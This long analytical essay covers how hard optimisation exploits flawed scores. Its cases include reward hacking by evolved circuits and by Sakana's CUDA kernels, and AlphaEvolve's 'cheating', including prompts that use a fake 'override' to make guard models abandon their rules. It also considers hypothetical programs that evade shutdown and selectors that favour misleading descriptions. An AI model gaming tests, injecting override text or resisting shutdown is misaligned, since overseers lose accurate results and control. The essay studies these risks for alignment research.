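A design's score is its true value plus an error, so a selector that looks for high scores favours both high true values and large positive errors. If true values and errors are independent and each follows the standard normal distribution, a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, then the scores have a standard deviation of √2. The largest of a million standard normal draws averages about 4.86, so the highest of a million scores averages 4.86 × √2, or about 6.9. Value and error vary equally, so on average each makes up half of the winning score, or about 3.44.

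The search has still helped, because a random design has an average true value of 0. But the error grows along with the true value. If the standard deviation of the errors were twice that of the true values, four fifths of the winning score would be error.

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes this effect for decisions in general. Someone who picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect disappointment, even if each estimate is right on average. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof. The chosen option's estimate is at least as high as the truly best option's estimate, and its true value is no higher than the best option's true value. The chosen option's overestimate is therefore at least as large as the error in the best option's estimate, and that error averages zero.

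In Smith and Winkler's basic example, every option has a true value of zero and the errors have a standard deviation of 1. The expected disappointment is 0.85 for three options and 1.54 for ten. It is smaller when the options' true values differ, because errors then change the choice less often. For three options with true values spaced one standard deviation apart, it is 0.54. The original paper gave 0.22, but Smith and Winkler published a correction in 2007 that traced the figure to a mistake in their simulation. Errors that all the options share also do less damage. If the predictor overrates every protein equally because it assumes the laboratory is too warm, the ranking stays the same.

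Smith and Winkler recommend a Bayesian correction, which treats each estimate as noisy evidence and combines it with prior beliefs. In the example with a million proteins, this would halve every score. The laboratory would still choose the same protein, because halving every score leaves the ranking unchanged, but it would expect 3.44 from that protein and get 3.44 on average. The correction changes the choice only if some scores are noisier than others.

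A well-calibrated predictor has in effect already made this correction. If 97 per cent of the proteins it rates at 0.97 work, a chosen protein with that rating will, on average, do as well as predicted. But the selector's choice will usually come from the top millionth of scores, where calibration is hard to check. If the laboratory tests 1,000 random proteins, there is only about a 0.1 per cent chance that any of them scores that high.

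The optimiser's curse is one form of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people use it as a target. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguish four mechanisms. The optimiser's curse is the regressional kind, in which selecting for high scores also selects for random error in them. In the extremal kind, a pattern that holds for ordinary designs breaks down for extreme ones. For example, proteins that grip plastic more tightly might digest it faster, but only until they grip too tightly to release it. In the causal kind, a design raises the measure without producing what the measure normally indicates, as when protein D made the sample lighter without digesting it. In the adversarial kind, someone else exploits the measure, as when a supplier tunes candidate proteins to get misleadingly high predictions.

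### Heavy-tailed errors

With normal errors, searching harder always brings some gain in true value. Kwa and colleagues proved that whether this holds depends on the tails of the error distribution, meaning how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. The normal distribution has light tails, so an error above 5 standard deviations is thousands of times rarer than one above 3. In a heavy-tailed distribution, extreme errors are much more common.

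Their proof models search as keeping only designs whose score reaches a threshold t, and then raising t. Write V for true value and X for error, and assume that the two are independent. If the errors have tails heavier than any exponential curve, and the tail of V is sufficiently lighter, then under mild conditions

E[ V | V + X ≥ t ] → E[V] as t → ∞.

The right-hand side is the average true value of a random design, so in the limit the search does no better than picking a design at random. If the errors' tails fall off faster than any exponential, and true value has no upper limit, the average on the left grows without bound. The results differ because, with heavy-tailed errors, a very high score most likely comes from a single enormous error and depends little on the design's true value.

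For example, if the true values are still standard normal and an error exceeds x with probability 1/x³ for any x above 1, about one design in a million has an error above 100.

| Random candidates | Winner's average true value, normal errors | Winner's average true value, heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 0.37 |
| 1 million | 3.44 | 0.036 |
| 1 billion | 4.30 | 0.0036 |

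With the heavy-tailed errors, comparing a thousand designs is better than picking one at random, but comparing a million is worse than comparing a thousand.

A probability can't exceed 1, so errors in predicting it can't have heavy tails in the strict sense, but rare, large errors can have a similar effect. Suppose the predictor wrongly rates one useless protein in 100,000 at 0.999, and never rates a working protein above 0.97. If the selector picks the highest-rated of 1,000 random proteins, there is about a 1 per cent chance that it picks one of these useless proteins. With a million proteins, the chance is 99.995 per cent.

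Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, which are networks that score a language model's responses. They examined the scores of 30,000 strings of random tokens and 16,000 responses from a language model, and also searched directly for strings with unusually high scores. The results were mostly consistent with light tails. This is only indirect evidence about the errors, since nobody knew the true values. The team also could not search all of the more than 10^2000 possible strings.

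Light-tailed errors are not enough if the errors depend on the true values. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which true values are standard normal and the score is exact for every design worth less than −1 or more than 1. The mediocre designs in between have normal errors with a standard deviation of 2. No tail is heavy, and the errors average zero at every true value. But a score above 6 is over a million times more likely to come from a mediocre design with a large positive error than from a design truly worth more than 6. So as the threshold rises, the average true value of the designs above it stops growing. Kwa and colleagues give the limit of this average as 0, but a direct calculation gives 1, because the better mediocre designs need slightly smaller errors to pass the threshold. They suspect that dependence between error and value explains why harder optimisation has made results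 worse in some experiments.

### When the score leaves something out

A score can also go wrong without any random error, because it omits something people value. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model a world with several features. People want more of each, but limited resources force trade-offs, and the score counts only some of the features. They prove that if maximisation settles on a final state, every omitted feature ends up at its lowest possible level. Otherwise the system could still raise the score by shifting resources from an omitted feature to one that counts.

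They also prove when this makes people worse off overall. Their condition, compactness, roughly means that nobody can keep changing the world in one direction forever without either running out of resources or pushing the world's value below any chosen level. If an omitted feature can fall far enough, compactness holds exactly when maximising any incomplete score eventually drives true value below any chosen level.

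Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, argues that compactness is the wrong condition, and uses an example with two features to show why. Let x be a protein's speed and y its stability (Neth's own features are happiness and beauty). Neither can fall below zero, true value is x + y, and the trade-off between them is

2^x + 2^y ≤ 20.

The best protein has x and y both at about 3.32, for a total of 6.64. A selector that scores only speed ends up with x at about 4.25 and y at zero, for a total of about 4.25. That is a loss if the laboratory began with a protein at (3, 3), worth 6, but a small gain if it began at (2, 2), worth 4, even though the score left out stability.

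Compactness holds in this example whichever protein the laboratory started with, so Neth considers it too weak to explain when maximisation does harm. It is also too strong, because it rules out any measure of value with a lower limit. There may well be a limit to how bad things can get, and the same failure can happen even if there is.

Neth proposes two other conditions. Under Minimal Balance, every truly best state keeps at least one omitted feature above its minimum, so maximising the score misses the best state but may still improve on the present. Under Actual Balance, some omitted feature is above its minimum now, and every feasible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the present state. Maximising the score then makes people worse off. The protein at (3, 3) meets this condition, but the one at (2, 2) does not.

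According to Neth's criticism, the result depends on how good things already are, which seems right. A laboratory with a poor protein has less to lose from an incomplete score than one with a good protein. These theorems all describe where maximisation ends but not how quickly it gets there, so a selector that picks the best of a million candidates may stop while the score and the true value are still rising together.

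### Why the discount factor drops out

A myopic objective does not reduce any of these effects. Write S(d) for the present score of design d, F(d) for what later choices would add to the total, and γ for the discount factor. The selector returns the design that maximises

S(d) + γ·F(d).

When γ is zero, it returns the design with the highest S(d). Now keep the candidates and the scores S(d) fixed:

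1. The optimisation power in bits depends only on how many designs score at least as well as the winner.
2. The divergence for the best of N random candidates depends only on N, as long as repeats are unlikely.
3. The true value and the error in the winner depend only on N and on how values and errors are distributed among the candidates.

None of these includes the discount factor, so a myopic selector that compares a million random proteins applies the full 20 bits of search pressure to the present score.

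Setting the discount factor to zero can even increase the pressure on the present score, because a myopic selector never gives up any of it for later gains. Suppose S(d) and γ·F(d) are independent and standard normal across a million candidates. By the same arithmetic as before, the winner's present score averages 3.44 under the far-sighted selector and 4.86 under the myopic one. About one design in 3,400 scores 3.44 or more, so the far-sighted selector applies only about 12 bits to the present score. If part of that score is error, the myopic selector's winner will have the larger error on average.

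*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proves a theorem about catastrophe that requires only a single choice. In its model, a system learns how the world works, chooses one policy and gets a score for the outcome, with no discount factor. A policy can cover many actions, so the result is more relevant to myopic selectors that return whole plans or programs than to those that return proteins.

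Marklund and colleagues compare the system with an uninformed policy, one that people choose without knowing anything about the world or about what they value. An untrained robot, for example, falls over and does little harm. They call a result catastrophic if its value falls below a safety threshold v, which is no higher than the value of the best uninformed policy. They prove that a perfect maximiser can reach the threshold only if its score contains at least

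(1/p) · D(v, w)

bits of information about what people value. Here p is the chance that a capable system could bring about one particular outcome, averaged over the ways the world might be and taken for the most attainable outcome. The number w is slightly above the value that would result from maximising an unrelated score, and D(v, w) is the divergence between two coins that land heads with probabilities v and w.

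If p is one in a million, v is 0.5 and w is 0.001, the score needs about 4 million bits, or half a megabyte, which people could easily supply. Marklund and colleagues suggest far larger numbers for a system that maintains a company's software. Specifying one outcome might take terabytes, and a sufficient list of alternatives might run to millions or billions of outcomes. How worrying the theorem is depends almost entirely on these estimates. The theorem also assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other, although a second version allows for groups of outcomes that share a value.

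The same paper treats search pressure as an adjustable setting, λ. The system chooses a policy at random, using the probabilities that maximise λ times the expected score, minus the divergence from the best uninformed policies. A small λ keeps the system close to those policies, and a very large one makes it a maximiser. Marklund and colleagues prove that, under a mild condition, some score with very little information about people's values still beats the uninformed baseline at some setting of λ, a result they call Goldilocks' Law. Developers could adjust λ and the discount factor independently.

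### Whether a shorter horizon shrinks the search

The proof above assumes a fixed set of candidates. A critic could object that a myopic objective leaves fewer candidates, because there are fewer single actions than sequences of actions. A system that can take ten actions at each step has ten options if it looks one step ahead and 10^50 if it plans fifty steps.

But one choice can contain many steps, like the 30-year plan discussed earlier. Suppose the laboratory wants a program of 1,000 tokens and each token can be any of 50,000. There are 50,000^1,000 such programs, or about 10^4,699. An agent that writes one token at a time, and plans each token with the finished program in mind, is searching this space. A myopic selector that chooses the whole program in one step is searching the same space. If the score S depends only on the finished program, then

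max over a₁ of max over a₂ of … max over a₁₀₀₀ of S(a₁, a₂, …, a₁₀₀₀) = max over whole programs of S,

where a₁ to a₁₀₀₀ are the tokens. With perfect search and no ties, the agent and the selector return the same program, and the search pressure is about 15,610 bits in both cases. Research on language models often treats text this way. Beirami and colleagues count each full response as one candidate, and in the model that Kwa and colleagues use, the reward depends only on the finished string.

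The objection does hold when each choice covers a small step and the score rates that step by itself. A selector that scored each token by itself would compare only 1,000 × 50,000, or 50 million, options in total, and could not search for a program whose parts are useful only together. MONA protects against multi-step reward hacking in a similar way. By Ngo's argument, the protection disappears if the score for each token is an accurate forecast of the best program that could follow.

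The objection also applies when a design can't react to events. The laboratory's proteins can't, but there are still 10^130 proteins to search, whatever the discount factor. Allowing designs to react makes the search space larger. Suppose an agent takes ten steps, chooses from ten actions at each, and sees one of two possible results after every action. There are 10^10 fixed sequences of actions. But if the agent can choose a different action for each history of results, there are 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023 such histories and therefore 10^1,023 possible strategies. A selector can search these strategies if it returns programs, because a program can include a rule for every history, but not if it is limited to fixed sequences.

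## What hard search has done to designs in practice

Engineers have run into these effects since the 1990s, using search procedures whose scores did not depend on what happened after they returned a design. Most of these procedures scored designs with a measurement or a test program rather than a predictor, but otherwise worked like the laboratory's selector. Several returned designs that scored well without doing what the engineers wanted, so a search can exploit a flawed score without any long-term aim. These designs were nearly always useless rather than dangerous.

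### Circuits that used more than their wiring

An evolutionary algorithm keeps a population of candidate designs, makes altered copies of those that score well, and repeats this for many generations. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes using one to design a circuit that could tell a 1 kHz signal from a 10 kHz one. The circuit had to fit into 100 cells in the corner of a reconfigurable chip. It had no clock, and so no obvious way to measure time. A string of 1,800 bits described each candidate, which allowed about 10^542 possible circuits.

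For each candidate, a computer configured the real chip, fed it five half-second bursts of each signal in random order, and measured the output. Write v_t for the output voltage added up over burst t. The score was

(1/10) · | k₁ · (sum of v_t over slow bursts) − k₂ · (sum of v_t over fast bursts) |,

which is high when the output differs greatly between the two signals. The constants k₁ and k₂ differ by less than 1 per cent. Thompson needed that small difference because, with both constants set to 1, circuits that merely copied their input to their output scored slightly above zero, and the search never got past them.

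By about generation 4,100, the best circuit did the task perfectly as far as Thompson could see on an oscilloscope. He then held cells at constant values to find out which ones mattered, and found 32 that did. Some of these had no wired path to the output, even through other cells, yet the circuit did worse when he held them constant. He suspected that they affected their neighbours through the power supply or by electromagnetic coupling.

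The score was accurate, but it covered only one corner of one chip in one room. The circuit worked across the range of about 10°C in which it had evolved, and made mistakes at 23.5°C and 43°C. When Thompson loaded the design onto another part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7 per cent, though another 100 generations of evolution restored perfect performance. He proposed scoring each candidate on about ten chips from different batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages.

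Bird and Layzell's *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (2002) reports a clearer case of a high score for the wrong result. Layzell wanted a network of ten transistors to produce a steady 25 kHz signal. Random networks of transistors almost never oscillate, so a score for oscillation alone could not guide the search. He therefore also rewarded any strong output, even noise. Ten of 20 runs then produced oscillators within 1 per cent of the target frequency.

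Some other circuits scored well without oscillating steadily. They had become radio receivers that used tracks on the circuit board as an aerial and amplified signals from nearby computers. The test took 20 samples over 2 milliseconds, and the radio signals were apparently steady for that long. The reward for strong output had made it possible for the search to find real oscillators, but it also let the radios score well.

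An oscilloscope revealed the radios, but in earlier experiments Layzell had found circuits that worked only with the oscilloscope attached. Some of the oscillators stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. Bird and Layzell note that tighter limits on the search would make circuits easier to understand, but would rule out unconventional designs, including new kinds of sensor.

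### Scores learned from data

Thompson and Layzell could test every candidate on real hardware. Where tests are expensive, engineers may instead fit a model to a fixed set of past results and search for the design the model rates highest. *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization* (2021) describes how this search moves to designs unlike any in the data, where the model's ratings are too high and the true values are low.

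Suppose a protein's speed is 10x − x², where x is how tightly it grips the plastic. The laboratory has tested only proteins with x spread evenly between 0 and 2. The best straight line through those results is 8x + 0.67, which is off by at most 0.67 in that range. A search that uses this line as its model and can go as far as x = 10 will pick x = 10, where the predicted speed is 80.7 but the true speed is zero. The best protein, at x = 5, has a speed of 25. The 2021 paper's remedy is to train a model whose predictions are not too high for designs just outside the data.

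It is harder to measure how true value changes as the search intensifies, because people would have to judge a great many outputs. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the people with a "gold" reward model, a network whose scores they treated as the truth. They trained other reward models on its labels, used those to select a language model's responses, and checked the selected responses against the gold model. For the best of N responses, the gain in true reward followed

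R(d) = d · (α − β·d), with d = √D,

where D is the divergence from the previous section, and α and β are constants that depend on the reward model. True reward rises at first, peaks at d = α/(2β), and is back where it started at twice that distance, which is four times the divergence. If the peak came at 1,000 candidates, or 5.9 nats, the selector would need about 50 billion candidates to lose everything it had gained. The number is so large because divergence grows only with the logarithm of N.

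Larger language models gained less from this selection, but the gap between measured and true reward was about the same. For reinforcement learning, the formula has ln d in place of the d inside the brackets. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that this version also fits methods that train a language model directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. Correcting for a known bias towards long answers did not fix the problem and may have made it worse.

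The 2022 curves measure the gap between two models, because the gold model stands in for people. They are good evidence that true reward can fall while measured reward rises, but weaker evidence about where true reward would peak if people did the judging.

### The AI CUDA Engineer

Graphics chips run small programs called kernels that do the operations a neural network needs. In February 2025 the Tokyo company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which used language models and an evolutionary search to write faster kernels. A test program checked each kernel's output and timed it. Sakana said about three quarters of the operations ran faster than the standard versions in PyTorch, a popular software library, and some ran 10 to 100 times as fast.

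Before the end of the month, an outside user found that some of the kernels were bogus, the newsletter Import AI (2025) reported. A memory flaw in the test program had let them bypass the check for correct output. Sakana confirmed this in a statement quoted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025). According to Techmeme's summary of a Nikkei Asia report, Sakana's chief executive, David Ha, said that the system had "cheated" and that the real gains were probably closer to 10 to 100 per cent. A 100 per cent gain would make a kernel twice as fast, rather than 100 times as fast.

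Sakana had used KernelBench, a set of 250 programming tasks made by Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab. The lab's *KernelBench v0.1* describes a similar trick. A kernel can do nothing and still pass if the test program reads its output from memory that already holds the right answer. Such a kernel is also very fast, so it goes to the top of the ranking. Other kernels contained real code that the program never called, and a standard library did the work instead.

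Later that year, Lange, Sun and colleagues at Sakana measured how much such flaws had inflated the results (*Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, 2025). A revised system averaged a speedup of 3.13 times on 200 KernelBench tasks, which fell to 1.49 times when they excluded the flawed tasks. Some kernels had fake speedups of 50 to 120 times.

Many of the flaws were unrelated to memory. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had identified about 40 problematic tasks. In some, the correct outputs were so small that rounding errors could obscure them. If every correct output is smaller than the error the test allows, a kernel that returns only zeros will pass. In others, the output hardly varied from one test to the next, so a kernel could pass by returning a fixed answer, similar to the hard-coded answers in the MONA experiments.

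Lange and colleagues built a stricter benchmark that runs each kernel with several inputs and starting conditions, and measures its speed in several ways. The best kernels still ran up to 2.5 times as fast as the standard versions. But the search had timed them on only one input size, and kernels for some simple operations performed worse at other sizes, as Thompson's circuit did at other temperatures. Kernels for a more complex image-recognition component kept their speed advantage.

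Sakana's original archive of about 30,000 kernels still needed cleaning a year later. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (March 2026) used it as a comparison for 59 problems. For each problem, the study took the fastest kernel marked correct and checked whether it gamed the test or merely called PyTorch. If it did, the study moved to the next fastest. This review catches many fakes, because fakes tend to be at the top of the ranking. But it can miss some, and the fastest kernel to pass is more likely than a slower one to be a fake it missed.

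A kernel that does nothing is harmless in an archive. Anyone who installed it would get wrong results, which could be serious in some uses, but the search did not select the kernel for that harm.

### Loopholes that AlphaEvolve found

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve applies a similar search to mathematics. A language model rewrites promising programs, and a test program supplied by the user scores the results. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) describes its use on 67 problems. Each program usually had a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to find the best mathematical object it could, and might compare millions. Its score depended only on what it found, so helping later programs would not have raised its score. Even so, the search exploited flaws in the test, which the paper calls a "cheating phenomenon".

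One problem asks how few triangles a large network can contain, given how many links it has. Each network gives a point (x, y), where x is the share of possible links that are present and y is the share of possible triangles. AlphaEvolve had to return 100 networks, and the aim was to trace the lowest possible curve. The first test program joined the points with straight lines and rewarded a small area underneath.

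The true curve bulges upwards in places, so a straight line between two points on it can pass below it. For example, halfway between the points (1/2, 0) and (2/3, 2/9) on the curve, the straight line is at 0.111, but no large network can get below about 0.119. AlphaEvolve spaced its points to cut off as much of the bulges as it could, and got a smaller area than the perfect answer would have.

Georgiev and colleagues recognised the mistake because mathematicians had already proved what the best possible answer was. For an unsolved problem, the same result might have looked like a discovery. They replaced the straight lines with limits that always hold, since the curve never falls and never rises more than three times as fast as x. The search then converged on the right answer. They had asked AlphaEvolve only for lists of numbers, without describing the problem, so it could exploit the flaw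 with no information about what the score was meant to measure.

Another problem asks for a polygon in which every corner has four other corners at the same distance from it. An early test treated distances as equal if they differed only slightly, and AlphaEvolve put many of the corners in almost the same place, so that their distances counted as equal. The team changed the score to penalise very short sides. The search then found polygons in which every corner had three others at the same distance, but never four.

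A test can also be exact but too narrow. In a tiling puzzle from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, the team scored programs only on grids whose side length was a perfect square, such as 36. AlphaEvolve found the best tiling for all of these, but one program scored this way performed inconsistently on other sizes.

Two experiments used cheap language models as part of the test. In one, programs had to identify a hidden mathematical function and could pay to ask a model simple questions about it. The model had instructions not to reveal the function, but it sometimes repeated the whole formula when a question was worded the right way. The best programs became faster at extracting the formula. The team then limited the model to yes-or-no answers, which worked better, although many of the answers were wrong.

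The other experiment was a logic puzzle with prizes of $0, $100 and $110 behind three doors. A program could ask three guards two yes-or-no questions. One guard always told the truth, one always lied, and one told the truth only about the prize behind a particular door. Cheap language models played the guards, and the score was the average prize over 36 arrangements.

Within minutes, the search found questions that guarantee $110 if the guards follow their rules. But the models playing the guards often made mistakes, so this correct solution earned only $83 on average. Clearer wording raised that to $94. The language model rewriting the programs then proposed to "attack the framework of the simulation itself". Later versions told the guards that a system error or an override required them to answer truthfully, and the last one earned the full $110.

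A trick had scored higher than the right answer. Thompson's algorithm changed bits at random and could find something to exploit only by chance, but a language model can work out from the results where a test is weak and target that weakness. The trick hurt nobody because the guards were simulated. But unlike a kernel that does nothing, the winning design worked, and text that gets another model to abandon its instructions could do harm outside a puzzle.

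### Where the score held up

AlphaEvolve also produced good mathematics. It slightly improved on the best known solution for 23 of the 67 problems and matched it for 36, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). One improvement was a set of 112 points on a 64-by-64 grid, no three of which form an isosceles triangle. Earlier researchers had guessed such a set existed but couldn't find one in many months of trying. Anyone can check the 112 points exactly, so the score contains no error for a search to exploit, and searching harder can only improve the result.

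Google DeepMind (2025) reported that a scheduling rule that AlphaEvolve found had been running in Google's data centres for over a year and recovered an average of 0.7 per cent of the company's computing resources. The rule is short, readable code, so engineers can understand it and fix it if it goes wrong.

Protein design is closer to the laboratory's problem, because nobody can be sure that a protein works until someone makes it. Suppose a selector returns a batch of proteins meant to bind to certain targets, and 11 per cent of them bind when the laboratory tests them.

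About eight in nine of these designs would fail, but the hit rate would still be useful. If each design has an independent 11 per cent chance of binding, a laboratory that tests 20 has about a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one that binds. The hit rate alone does not show how far off the predictions were, because it would be the same whether the predictor had given every design an 11 per cent chance, which is right on average, or a 90 per cent chance, which is about eight times too high. Either way, the laboratory learns which designs bind by testing them, and a protein that simply fails to bind wastes little more than the test.

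## The harm that a single design can carry

A design that works can do more damage than one that fails, because people build it, release it or run it, and its effects continue after the selector has stopped. A protein that fails to bind, for example, wastes a test. A single design could cause serious harm in at least five ways, even if the selector gives no weight to its next choice.

### Side effects outside the score

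Landfills often sit on a plastic sheet that keeps polluted water out of the ground. If the laboratory scores bacteria by the tonnes of plastic they remove, digesting the sheet raises a strain's score slightly. The selector therefore picks a strain that digests the sheet over an otherwise identical strain that leaves it alone. Damage to the water supply doesn't lower the score, because the score measures only the plastic removed.

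If somebody notices the problem, they can exclude the liner. The same is true of any other side effect people think of, and most of the rest are probably minor. Readers of Veedrac's *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* (2022), an essay on why a system without goals could still be dangerous, debated whether hard search makes serious side effects likely. One pointed out that most highly optimised outputs are harmless, such as a measurement of a piece of wood to atomic precision, which is only a number on paper.

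Veedrac agreed that the number was safe, but for a different reason: a number leaves little room for anything else. That reason does not apply to the shortest program that would get the measurement made if someone ran it. On this view, which seems right, the danger depends on how much of the world a design can change as well as on how hard the search is.

A later comment argued that we should expect serious side effects because human life depends on many quantities staying within narrow ranges, such as the oxygen in the air and the virulence of viruses. Optimising hard for anything else, it argued, tends to push some of them out of range. This argument treats a perfectly optimised world as a random draw from all possible worlds. But a selector of proteins can only choose a chain of amino acids, and most of these quantities would be the same whichever chain it chose. A living strain that reproduces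 can change more of them.

### Approval won by misleading the reviewer

Suppose a safety committee reviews each strain before release, and the selector chooses both the strain and its written description. It scores each pair by the predicted probability that the committee will approve. One description opens with the risk to the liner and has a 0.4 chance of approval. Another gives the same facts in a table on the last page and has a 0.9 chance. The selector returns the second, and every sentence in it is true. A discount factor of zero doesn't remove this or other incentives to control present approval, because the whole gain comes within one choice.

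Evan Hubinger, who co-wrote *Open Problems with Myopia*, is optimistic about myopic systems but accepts this risk. In *A positive case for how we might succeed at prosaic AI alignment* (evhub, 2021), he discussed a scheme in which a person's approval guides the system. He expected a myopic optimiser in that scheme to exploit the approval signal in unsafe ways, though not to act deceptively. He called such exploitation less bad than deception but still a serious problem.

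A commenter on the same post, leogao, argued that if people can be sure a system isn't trying to deceive them, they can spot unwanted behaviour fairly easily, because it is much harder to escape notice by luck than on purpose. But a large search makes a lucky escape more likely. Suppose one description in 10,000 would lead the committee to overlook the risk. If the selector compares ten descriptions, the chance that at least one is misleading in this way is 0.1 per cent. If it compares 50,000, the chance is 99.3 per cent, and the selector will probably choose a misleading description, because a committee that sees no problem is the most likely to approve.

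The laboratory can take approval out of the score and have its own staff write the descriptions, but the strain itself can still be misleading. Suppose every strain has to pass a 60-day trial, and the score includes the probability of passing. A strain that starts to damage the liner on day 90 will do better than one that starts on day 30, and may look as safe as one that never damages it.

### Designs that last

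The selector's own survival doesn't affect its choice, so it would return the same strain today even if the laboratory planned to delete the selector tomorrow. But the score for that single choice can still count the plastic a strain digests over the next 30 years. A strain has to survive to keep digesting plastic, so such a score favors strains that persist.

Suppose that at the end of any year the staff might wipe out a strain, perhaps because they have found a problem with it or want to use the site for something else. One strain removes 12 tonnes a year and is easy to get rid of, so the predictor gives it a 10 per cent chance of removal each year. Another removes only 10 tonnes but is so hard to get rid of that its chance is 1 per cent. If a strain digests m tonnes a year and faces a yearly chance q of removal, its expected total over T years is

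m · (1 − (1 − q)^T) / q.

| Years the score counts | Easily removed strain | Hard-to-remove strain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.0 tonnes | 10.0 tonnes |
| 5 | 49.1 tonnes | 49.0 tonnes |
| 6 | 56.2 tonnes | 58.5 tonnes |
| 30 | 114.9 tonnes | 260.3 tonnes |

From the sixth year on, the selector favors the strain that people would struggle to remove, although nobody asked for that property. Being hard to remove raises a strain's score because a strain that is removed stops digesting plastic. A far-sighted agent has much the same reason to stay switched on. Here the search produces a strain that persists, even though the selector has no goal of persisting and the strain has no goals at all.

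The figure of 1 per cent could also have another explanation. The staff are unlikely to remove a strain that is hard to kill, but they are also unlikely to remove one whose damage they probably won't detect, because they act on what they know. The formula treats these cases alike, so a long score can favour hidden damage even if approval is not part of it.

A strain that spreads can score even higher if the score counts plastic removed anywhere. Suppose a strain removes 10 tonnes a year from each landfill it occupies, and the number of landfills doubles every five years. Over 30 years it removes 10 × 5 × (1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32) = 3,150 tonnes, compared with 300 for an equally long-lived strain that stays put. Counting only the original landfill removes the reward for spreading but doesn't discourage it, and a hardier strain may spread more easily anyway.

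A long score can be useful because people often want durable things, such as bridges. Shortening the score to one year would stop it rewarding persistence but would not penalise persistence, so the hard-to-remove strain would still win if it digested 13 tonnes in its first year. To avoid such strains, the laboratory has to select for easy removal explicitly. It could deduct points for every year that a strain outlives its planned end, or accept only strains that need a nutrient the staff supply. Even then, bacteria mutate, and natural selection in the landfill will favour whichever variants survive, whatever the laboratory's score rewarded.

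### Designs that act

A program can be an agent with its own aims, and a selector that compares programs may have good reason to rank such a program first. Alex Turner gave the core of the argument in a comment on Hubinger's post. Suppose two roads lead to a shop and one of them may be closed. A plan that always gets there has to use a different road depending on which one is closed.

Suppose there are ten such forks, each with one road closed at random. A fixed route has a 1 in 1,024 chance of reaching the shop, while a program that looks at each fork and takes the open road always arrives. A selector that maximises the probability of arrival will choose the program that looks. Turner pointed out that, for a large enough task, one of the obstacles could be designers trying to shut the system down.

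In the landfill, the candidates might be programs that control the temperature, order supplies and answer messages from staff. If the score is the plastic removed over 30 years, and the predictor predicts that somebody will order a shutdown in year eight, a program that evades the order will score higher than one that obeys it. A myopic selector would then return a program with a reason to protect itself.

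Such a design is more worrying than a hardy bacterium. *Agents are dangerous*, an introduction to the theory of agents, gives two reasons. An agent searches for ways to reach its goal, so it can use anything that its model of the world covers, and it can give itself more power to optimise. A bacterium can digest plastic and divide, but it can't plan to get more resources.

People could also build an agent because a text recommended it. *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a forum post, objects that if someone asked LawZero's system how to cure cancer, the steps it returned could include building an agent to find the cure.

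In a similar story by Veedrac, a developer has a language model that has no wants, keeps no memory between runs, and can do the equivalent of about ten seconds of human thought at a time. The developer asks for the best way to get lots of paperclips by tomorrow, and the model suggests buying them online. When the developer asks for a better way, the model prints a short script that prompts the model for a list of ideas, prompts it to write code for each idea, and runs the code.

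The developer reads the script and decides not to run it. Veedrac then imagines what could have happened if the developer had. The script might have crashed, or placed a dozen unwanted orders. In the worst version, one run of the model identifies poor coordination between the pieces and generates code to fix it. The programs spread across the local computers and improve one another, until one group starts keeping shared records and shuts the others down. The model had no goal of becoming an agent. It produced one because an agent was an effective tool for the job. The title means that optimisation is the source of the danger, and agents are one way it does harm.

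Veedrac thinks the danger remains even without agents. If a developer only wants advice on running a paperclip factory, the best factory might use machines that copy themselves, and anyone who controlled those machines could do enormous harm by giving them the wrong instructions. Veedrac distinguishes this from Yudkowsky's position that the danger lies in searching over possible futures. The model in the story doesn't search when it answers. Training has made its answers good, and very good answers to broad questions can include dangerous things.

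One critic in the comments thought that this separated agency too sharply from the power to optimise, because carrying out a plan requires thinking along the way, so a system can't do all the clever work first and leave the execution to something simple. Veedrac replied that the script does produce its actions one at a time, as it needs them. The critic also said, fairly, that the essay read more like a story than an argument. The story shows that a model without goals could return an agent, but not how likely a crude script would be to grow into a dangerous one. The example with the ten forks gives a better reason to expect agents from a selector, because programs that react score higher there.

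The developer in the story was safe because the model did nothing to get the script run. A laboratory has less of that protection because it runs its selector to use the output. It can instead limit what the selector can return. Donald Hobson, another commenter on Hubinger's post, suggested searching every arrangement of 100 atoms for the one that best transmits a turning force, doing the same for other small parts, and having human engineers assemble them. The engineers would inspect each result as a still picture and delete anything that looked like a computer. Hobson admitted a search over a trillion atoms might find an agent, but thought looking at it would be safe if nobody built it. The drawback is that people have to do all the long-term planning.

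### Where the foresight goes

Yudkowsky doubts that a myopic system can do useful long-term work without bringing back the danger. Hubinger's post proposed looking for a simple, probably myopic kind of agent that could do everything people want from advanced AI but would never have a reason to deceive them. In reply, Yudkowsky asked how such a system would design a nanosystem, a machine built from molecules, that has useful effects over hours and days. He thought it irrelevant whether the system's parts were short-sighted, because the long time horizon is in "the actual work and actual problem being solved by the system".

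The commenter TekhneMakre summarised this as a conservation law: if an AI's plans reliably have specific, distant effects that somebody chose, the AI must have reasoned about distant effects. Yudkowsky replied, "Endorsed."

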